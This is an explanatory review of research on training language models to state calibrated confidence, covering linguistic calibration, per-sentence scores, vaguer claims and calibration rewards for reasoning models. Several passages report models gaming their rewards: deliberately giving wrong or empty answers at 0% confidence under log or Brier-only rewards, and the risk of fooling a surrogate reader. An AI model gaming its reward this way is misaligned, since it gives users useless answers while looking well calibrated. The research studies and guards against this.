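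## How did Band et al. train their model, and how well did it work?

Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Without special training, this model writes paragraphs that state nearly everything as fact. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to attach confidence statements to its claims, then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs from which a reader could make a good forecast. They call the model LC SFT after the first step and LC RL after the second, where LC stands for linguistic calibration.

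Band and colleagues took all their training questions from TriviaQA, using 10,000 for fine-tuning, 20,000 to train a simulated reader and 40,000 for reinforcement learning. One TriviaQA question, which they used for testing, asks which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples (*Treasure Island*). The same question can also illustrate how each training step works.

### Learning to hedge from eight paragraphs

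Anthropic's Claude first turns the question into an open request for a paragraph about the book. The untrained Llama model then writes eight different paragraphs. Its prompt contains eight example paragraphs on other topics. GPT-4 wrote these examples, and the researchers checked them against Wikipedia.

Suppose that six of the eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island*, one names *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and one names *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, all without expressing any doubt. Claude merges them into a single summary and adds confidence statements based on how often each claim appears, so the summary might give *Treasure Island* a 75% chance. It does the same for other claims, such as the boy's name or what he overhears, and mixes percentages with phrases like "I am fairly sure". The researchers then fine-tune Llama on 10,000 request-summary pairs. They call this step summary distillation,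 because the model learns to write in one attempt what would otherwise take eight samples and a stronger model.

Summary distillation works like sampling several short answers, but with whole paragraphs, and it has the same weakness. It doesn't use the accepted answer, so a mistake that appears in all eight paragraphs would be stated with full confidence in the summary.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

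The second step, which Band and colleagues call decision-based reinforcement learning, uses the accepted answer. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the accepted answer. The trained model's paragraph gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer* and 5% to another book. If the reader adopts these probabilities, the reward is log 0.75, or about −0.29.

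If the paragraph had mentioned only *Tom Sawyer*, the reader would have given *Treasure Island* a probability of 0, and the log score would have been minus infinity. The researchers therefore count any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes −9.2 the worst possible log score. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the model more likely to write paragraphs that get a higher reward than expected and less likely to write those that get a lower one.

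PPO needs a very large number of paragraphs, and having people or Claude read them all would be slow and expensive. Band and colleagues instead trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude. LC SFT wrote paragraphs for the 20,000 reader-training questions, Claude made a forecast from each one, and two smaller models learned to reproduce those forecasts:

- ExtractAnswers lists the answers that the paragraph offers, such as "Treasure Island; The Wonderful Wizard of Oz; The Adventures of Tom Sawyer". It has 3 billion parameters, because a larger model would not have fitted into memory with the others.
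- ForecastProbs takes the question, the paragraph and one answer, and returns a probability for that answer. It is another copy of Llama 2 7B that starts from LC SFT's weights.

Band and colleagues argue that small models can do this because reading isn't fundamentally hard. When a paragraph gives a percentage for each answer, the reader mostly has to copy the percentages.

### Two penalties and a side effect

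To keep the reader's probabilities adding up to 1, the normalisation penalty subtracts 5 times the difference between their total and 1. In the *Treasure Island* example, the probabilities of the three named books total 95%. If the reader lists only those books, the penalty is 0.25, nearly as large as the 0.29 lost for giving the right book only 75%.

The other penalty protects against flaws in the surrogate reader. A model in training could find odd paragraphs that lead the surrogate to a high score but would only confuse a person. For each paragraph, the researchers therefore subtract

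$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z \mid q)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the paragraph $z$ after the request $q$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z \mid q)$ is the probability that LC SFT gives it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is one point for a paragraph that the model is about 22,000 times more likely to write than LC SFT is. The model can therefore change its hedges, but it loses points if its writing drifts far from that of LC SFT.

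The reward encourages overconfidence when the right answer may be something the model has never heard of, because any probability that a paragraph leaves open can't match the accepted answer and so adds nothing to the reward. Suppose the right answer is A with a probability of 60%, B with 20%, and something the model can't name with the remaining 20%. A paragraph that gives A and B those probabilities and leaves the rest open gets an average reward of about −3.5, including a normalisation penalty of 1. A paragraph that gives A 75% and B 25% averages about −2.3, although both numbers are too high. The reward also encourages the model to name alternatives, which the doctor choosing a treatment needed.

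### Results on trivia

For a fair comparison, Band and colleagues also trained a model called Factuality RL, starting from Llama 2 7B and using the same training data. Its reward is a prediction of whether the paragraph contains the right answer, which gives it no reason to hedge, and it never learns to express confidence. For both kinds of reinforcement learning, they took the five saved versions with the highest reward on held-out questions and kept the one with the lowest ECE.

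The table shows results for TriviaQA questions that the models hadn't seen. Claude 2.0 simulated the reader for 11,313 questions, and people read the paragraphs for about 1,000. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer is right.

| Model | Accuracy, simulated reader | ECE, simulated reader | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality RL | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
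| LC SFT | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| LC RL | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

LC RL's ECE is less than a third of Factuality RL's, but this comparison makes LC RL look better than it should. Factuality RL's paragraphs contain no confidence statements, so the researchers set the simulated reader's confidence in them to 100%. Factuality RL's ECE therefore equals its error rate, as Forecaster C's did, and any sensible hedging would lower that ECE. The human readers also took Factuality RL's paragraphs as almost completely certain.

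Comparing LC SFT with LC RL is more informative, since both models hedge but only LC RL has had the reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.166 with LC SFT to 0.108 with LC RL, and accuracy rose by almost four percentage points. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence fell only from about 78% to 76%, so most of the improvement in ECE came from getting more answers right.

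The human results show the same pattern but are less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for ECE, 0.135 to 0.192 for LC SFT and 0.091 to 0.145 for LC RL, overlap slightly. The readers were also reporting how much confidence a paragraph expressed, rather than forecasting an answer they didn't know. They saw the accepted answer so that they could mark the paragraph's top answer right or wrong, and they had to ignore what they already knew. For example, a reader who remembered that *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has no ship full of pirates couldn't use that to make a better forecast.

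LC RL could have a low ECE without being informative, as Forecaster A did by always stating its average accuracy. Band and colleagues checked for this with reliability diagrams. Both LC models expressed a wide range of confidence, and their accuracy rose with their confidence and stayed close to it. The paper's tables don't include AUROC or the Brier score, so it's harder to tell how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

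To find out whether reinforcement learning did more than help the model imitate Claude's summaries, the researchers also tested the summaries. For each test question, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, Claude merged them, and the simulated reader used the result. This gave an accuracy of 63.7% and an ECE of 0.112, about the same as LC RL achieved with one paragraph and no help from Claude. On the science questions in SciQ, LC RL's ECE was clearly better (0.213 against 0.295). The model fine-tuned on the summaries was less well calibrated than the summaries were, and reinforcement learning more than made up the difference on both tests.

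### Other subjects, and GPT-4

The researchers then tested the models, without retraining them, on SciQ, Jeopardy and BioASQ. The Jeopardy questions also test general knowledge and come from the television quiz show, while biomedical experts wrote the BioASQ questions. The table also includes GPT-4, once with a plain request and once with eight example summaries in its prompt. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both measured with the simulated reader.

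| Test | Factuality RL | LC SFT | LC RL | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, example summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 | 78.0%, 0.220 | 80.4%, 0.119 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 77.6%, 0.224 | 80.3%, 0.130 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 66.2%, 0.338 | 70.5%, 0.225 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 | 62.1%, 0.379 | 61.4%, 0.281 |

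LC RL has a lower ECE than LC SFT on all four tests, which is good evidence that the model learned something more general than facts about TriviaQA during reinforcement learning. On SciQ, most of the improvement seems to come from expressing less confidence. Accuracy rose by only two points, while average confidence fell from about 86% to 78%, assuming both models are overconfident in every bin.

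One Jeopardy question shows how hedging helps when the model's first guess is wrong. It asks what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, also invented for guns. Factuality RL's paragraph credits him with the Maxim machine gun and never mentions the right answer, the silencer. LC RL also puts the Maxim gun first, at 50%, but gives the silencer 25%. Both answers are scored as wrong on accuracy, but a reader of LC RL's paragraph learns that the silencer is a real possibility.

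On BioASQ, an ECE of 0.342 is still poor. Combined with an accuracy of 38.9%, it is consistent with an average confidence of about 73%, so a doctor who trusted these paragraphs would expect to be right almost twice as often as they would be. For example, when asked which type of GTPase (a kind of enzyme) a cell needs for amino acids to activate the protein complex mTORC1, LC RL gave a 70% chance to mTORC1 itself and only 10% to the correct answer, Rag GTPases. The reward's bias against leaving probability unassigned may have contributed, because a small model is more often unable to name the right answer to a specialist question. A simpler explanation is that the model learned how much to hedge on trivia but didn't learn that its answers are much less accurate in biomedicine.

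Band and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4 results that even a small model with weak knowledge can be well calibrated if it has the right training objective. That is fair for trivia, where LC RL had a lower ECE than every version of GPT-4 they tried. But plain GPT-4 doesn't hedge, so its ECE is again just its error rate. Asking GPT-4 to include probabilities barely changed its ECE on TriviaQA (0.220 to 0.212), while giving it the eight example summaries lowered it to 0.119 without training. GPT-4 also answered correctly far more often than LC RL. For biomedical questions, GPT-4 with the example summaries is the better choice because it had both higher accuracy and lower ECE.

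### Biographies

Band and colleagues tested whether the model was careful beyond a paragraph's main point by asking for biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task none of the models had trained on. Claude split each biography into separate claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia.

| Model | Accuracy of claims | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality RL | 39.9% | 0.601 |
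| LC SFT | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| LC RL | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, plain | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 |

The model's confidence statements also work for claims throughout the text, and reinforcement learning again improves them, though the calibration error of 0.266 is still large. More of LC SFT's claims were true than Factuality RL's, but it probably doesn't know more about the people in the biographies, since it got fewer trivia questions right. Band and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to less precise claims. Factuality RL's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne is full of dates, any of which can be wrong, while LC RL's has none. Readers of a vaguer biography are misled less often but also learn less, and the accuracy figure measures only the first effect.

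### What the method still needs

The researchers name three limitations. Many of LC RL's confidence statements are plain percentages, so the experiments provide little evidence about phrases such as "I believe". The experiments also use trivia questions in place of the questions people face when they make real decisions. Finally, the method needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

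The evidence also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and training used eight large graphics processors and many calls to Claude. Later researchers working on long texts have mostly made the problem easier to train for or measure by scoring the text directly, without a reader who has a question to answer.

### Scoring the text directly

At about the same time as Band and colleagues, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, replaced the correctness label with a range of scores. An evaluator rates a response on a scale such as 0 to 5, and the model's confidence is a probability for each score, for example a 20% chance that its summary deserves a 2, 50% a 3 and 30% a 4. The model is calibrated if this distribution matches the evaluator's.

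They developed three measures of the match and found that they complement each other, so none is enough alone. Larger models were not always better calibrated, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions. Comparing several samples worked especially well for factual questions, and fine-tuning and adjusting the temperature both helped. This approach suits responses that are partly right, but a reader can't tell from a likely score of 3 out of 5 which part to distrust.

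*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measures calibration on individual claims. The researchers had seven models write long answers, used GPT-4o to split the answers into claims and check each one, and compared several ways of getting a confidence for a claim. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, showing the model each claim and reading its probability of "True" gave an ECE of 0.326. Using the share of extra sampled answers that supported the claim reduced the ECE to 0.100.

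Calibration depended heavily on how the samples were counted. One version counted only samples that supported or contradicted the claim, ignoring those that didn't mention it, and had an ECE of 0.374. The error was probably this high because made-up details tend to appear in only one sample. No other sample contradicts them, so this version gives them full confidence, even though their absence from the other samples suggests they were made up.

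The paper also found that models look better calibrated over whole responses than over claims, because the errors partly cancel, as they can within one bin of an ECE. Suppose half of a response's claims have 90% confidence and 70% of them are true, while the other half have 30% confidence and 50% are true. The average confidence is 60% and 60% of the claims are true, so a single score for the response would look perfect. Even so, scores built from individual claims were better than scores for the whole response. For the same biographies, asking about the whole response gave an ECE of 0.451, while combining the verdicts on its claims gave 0.272.

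### A number after every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, where 10 is full confidence. They argue that software can read and filter these scores more easily than hedges. For example, a hospital's system could hide every sentence with a score below 8.

They too use reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward, but a fact-checker takes the place of the reader. It compares each sentence with web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality $f$ between 0 and 1. If the model's confidence is $c$, the sentence earns

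$$1 + \frac{f \log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)}{R_{\max}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a constant that sets the scale. The reward is highest when $c = f$. A completely false sentence with a confidence of 0.1 earns exactly as much as a completely true one with 0.9, because the researchers want the model to flag its false statements, and this part of the reward doesn't punish it for making them. That would allow a model to fill its answers with obvious falsehoods, so they added rewards for being informative. They report that the length and accuracy of the answers stayed about the same.

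Band et al. trained Llama 3 8B on requests about people, places and things that users had mentioned to chatbots (WildHallu), and also tested it on biographies. To compare methods, they had each one score the same fixed answers sentence by sentence. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if ranking the sentences by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by factuality, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Of the two training algorithms, GRPO compares the rewards of several new responses to a request, while DPO learns from pairs of responses with the same text, one with the fact-checker's scores and the other with random wrong scores.

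| Method | Brier, WildHallu | ECE, WildHallu | Rank correlation, WildHallu | Brier, biographies | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among samples (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
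| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The untrained model had a low ECE on WildHallu, but its scores were almost useless for telling which sentences were true, and its ECE was four times as high on biographies. Models trained with either kind of reinforcement learning were well calibrated on both tests. They ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled answers, so the clear gains were in calibration and speed. Scoring while writing was 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining DPO's scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, which suggests that the two methods detect different errors.

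Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and the squared difference between confidence and factuality, but the logarithmic reward worked better. They point out that the logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, but so is the squared difference. The logarithmic reward probably worked better than the squared difference because it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly.

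These results don't show whether scoring each sentence works better than Band and colleagues' hedged paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because verbal hedges don't suit automatic scoring, although Band and colleagues had used Claude to turn such hedges into numbers for their biographies. The ECE values in the two papers aren't comparable either, since the base models, fact-checkers and units of text all differ. The hedged paragraphs can also include alternative answers, which the sentence scores don't provide. A reader who sees a 3 after "The gene is GAA" learns that the sentence is probably false, but not that the gene might be HEXA.

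### Making the claim vaguer instead

Training unintentionally made Band and colleagues' model write imprecise claims in its biographies. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme deliberately make uncertain answers less precise. For example, if a model's best guess for the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles, but it isn't sure, it would answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer.

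Their method samples 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and groups those that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer and adds the others, closest in meaning first, so the set might start with Los Angeles, then add New York and then Chicago. At each stage, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes those outside it. The researchers then use graded questions to decide how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover. A statistical test guarantees that, with high probability, the error rate on similar questions will stay below a chosen limit.

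One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center in Ukraine" was correct. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen because GPT-4 gets many of them wrong, factuality rose steadily as the claims became vaguer, and the guarantee held. The method clearly beat abstention, where the model declines to answer its least certain questions. Its factuality was even higher than that of GPT-4o, which answers 38.2% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o gave specific answers, such as cities and years, while the method could give vaguer claims, which the graders accepted if they were relevant and consistent with the right answer.

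Jiang and colleagues estimated how much new information each claim adds to the question, and found that this amount fell steadily as factuality rose. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims directly, without the 100 samples. When they asked this version for more certainty in biographies, a larger share of its claims were true.

A vague claim is easy to use in a report or database because it needs no percentage and is usually true. It is less useful when a decision depends on the details. For example, if a patient has a 60% chance of condition A and a 40% chance of condition B, the note "an inherited disorder" may be true either way, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between the treatments for A and B.

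Yeh and colleagues (2026) keep the claim as it is and change only the hedge around it. Their method works on finished answers, so it avoids one of the obstacles Band and colleagues named, the need to retrain the model that wrote them. It can derive a confidence score from the model's own wording, from token probabilities or from the spread of meanings among sampled answers. They report better calibration than prompting methods achieve, with almost no information lost between the confidence score and the final wording. But if the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the new wording won't help readers do so either.

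## How can reinforcement learning teach a reasoning model to report calibrated confidence?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers usually train such models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does best by always guessing. RLVR also never penalizes the model for claiming 99% confidence in a bad guess, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

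Damani and colleagues measured ECE before and after RLVR in two experiments with Qwen2.5 7B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did the same in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, using the newer Qwen3 8B and a collection of maths problems called DeepScaleR.

| Model and training questions | ECE on the trained subject | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
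| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths (Big-Math) | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths (DeepScaleR) | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

In all three experiments, RLVR lowered ECE on the subject used for training and raised it on others. The HotpotQA figures suggest why. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% during training, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose more than confidence did, from 39.7% to 63.0%, so the gap between them narrowed. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%), so the gap widened.

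### Rewarding the answer and its probability together

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is the correctness label $a$ minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer at 100% confidence gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer at 100% gets −1, and any answer at 0% gets 0. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward, written as $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the confidence.

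One worry is that the model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays better than an honest attempt. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance, answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

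The theorem depends on how much weight the reward gives to correctness. With half the weight, honest reporting would earn $p^2 - p/2$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model would then earn more by deliberately failing, with a confidence of 0, on every question it would probably get wrong. A weight of 1 is the smallest that rules this out. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR model with only the Brier score as its reward, accuracy fell to 0 because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

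### Why the logarithmic score fails here

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. If it replaces the squared error in the reward, honest reporting earns

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p) = p - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence still earns exactly 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward, Brier | Honest reward, logarithmic |
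|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1 for a right answer, honest reporting earns less than 0 on average when the answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. A larger bonus lowers this threshold, to about 2% with a bonus of 5, but can't eliminate it. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough bonus does remove the incentive to fail on purpose for any proper score whose penalties have an upper limit, which excludes the logarithmic score.

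A toy task compared training with the Brier score and the logarithmic score. In each example, the model saw up to five random draws from a hidden probability distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 but a perfect ECE and Brier score, both 0.

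The collapse doesn't always happen in practice. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size. The prompt may matter too, because it mentioned the invalid answer in the toy task but not on HotpotQA.

Band and colleagues also used a logarithmic reward, based on the probability that a reader gives to the accepted answer. A deliberately wrong paragraph leads the reader to give that answer almost no probability, so it gets the worst possible score. In RLCR, however, the confidence is a prediction about the model's own answer, and the model can make this prediction easy by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

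### Training on questions with missing evidence

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question requires two specific paragraphs. The researchers kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so the training data included many questions that couldn't be answered from the text.

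The model wrote 32 responses to each question. Every response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence level. GRPO then made the better responses to each question more likely.

One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with both paragraphs missing. The RLVR model answered "American". The RLCR model reasoned from the French and Italian films in the remaining text, answered "French" and gave this a confidence of 40%. (The accepted answer is "Lithuanian-born French".)

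The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and averages over six other tests. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's responses and predicts whether they are right. It was trained on the grades using the logarithmic score, which is safe in this case because the classifier can't change the answers.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, other tests |
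|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| RLVR and linear probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

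RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy. But its Brier score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.235 a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 62.1%. Most of the improvement over RLVR's 0.37 therefore comes from matching average confidence to accuracy, and only a small part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

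The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires a second large model. On the other tests, its ECE was close to RLCR's (0.24 against 0.21), though RLCR ranked answers considerably better. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because the same network produces the answer and the confidence, or because the model must keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

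Telling the RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113. The RLVR model's ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when it was told to write the same kind of analysis. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, and a user who wants short responses can keep much of it without the analysis.

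### What the averages on other subjects hide

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 covers very different results on the six tests that were not part of its training.

| Test | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
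| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The model seems to have carried over some of the confidence it learned on HotpotQA, where it got 62.1% right. It was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence, because it gave too few wrong answers for overconfidence to produce an error that large. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence there was about 61%. If it was overconfident in every bin on SimpleQA, a harder test, its average confidence fell to about 46%, still far above its accuracy of 12%.

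RLVR had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA only because it behaved like Forecaster C on an easy test. Its AUROC there was 0.50.

RLCR also doesn't stop a model from making things up. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLVR model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted that he was not well known in the field. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The lower confidence would warn a user, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to leave the question unanswered.

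### Mathematics and other models

The second experiment used 15,000 problems from Big-Math, all with numerical answers so that a program could grade them reliably. RLCR's analyses of these problems tended to be generic and rarely pointed to a particular step, so the researchers also trained a version with a short supervised warm-up. Before starting RLCR, they took 500 of the original model's solutions, had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write a critical analysis of each without giving a confidence number, and fine-tuned on the results.

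| Method | Accuracy, maths | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On maths, the classifier ranked answers much better than plain RLCR, which caught up only with the warm-up. But the warm-up version lost seven points of accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%.

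Repeating the HotpotQA experiment with two other models gave weaker results. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR lowered ECE from RLVR's 0.38 to 0.09, but its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant confidence. With Qwen3 8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than that of a constant confidence. AUROC was 0.58 for both models, compared with 0.69 for Qwen2.5 7B.

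### Why stated confidence can stay high during training

Wang and colleagues suggest that such weak results occur because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes, so it depends on which confidence values the model tends to state before training. They call the distribution of these values the confidence prior.

When sampled ten times on each DeepScaleR training problem, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

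To see how this slows learning, suppose a model chooses among confidence values $c_1, c_2, \dots$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$. Each value $c_i$ has an expected reward $u_i$, and the average reward over the model's choices is $J$. Every probability comes from an adjustable number called a logit, $\eta_i$, and training changes each logit in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

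The factor $\pi_i$ is the problem. However good a confidence value is, training hardly strengthens it if the model rarely states it.

A model might report 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other, when its answer has a 30% chance of being right. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for reporting 95% and 0.21 for reporting 30%. But the gradient toward reporting 30% is only about 0.004, because the model rarely does so. If it reported each value half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. Wang and colleagues use groups of eight responses, and 92% of such groups would contain no reports of 30%.

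This calculation simplifies the actual training. GRPO also divides the rewards by how much they vary within a group, but Wang and colleagues treat that divisor as fixed. A real network shares its weights across questions, so what it learns about low confidence on one question can carry over to others.

The experiments support at least part of the argument. After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B still gave one of its three most common confidence values in 68% of its responses to maths tests. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard technical problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

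Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC fell during training for three methods, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68, and conclude that the models had not learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their tests on eight maths benchmarks, however, Qwen3 8B's average AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after RLCR. One likely reason is that their training procedure kept only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and answers to these are the hardest to judge.

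High starting confidence doesn't always last. Qwen2.5 7B also began at about 93% on average, but after RLCR its confidence on HotpotQA covered the whole range, with many answers rated between 40% and 80%. Damani and colleagues used a model without post-training, sampled 32 responses per question instead of eight, and deliberately included questions with missing evidence. Any of these differences could have made low confidence values appear more often and earn more reward.

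Guo and colleagues also got good results without a special starting point. On factual questions, training with the RLCR reward lowered their model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, below the 0.23 the model would get by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence.

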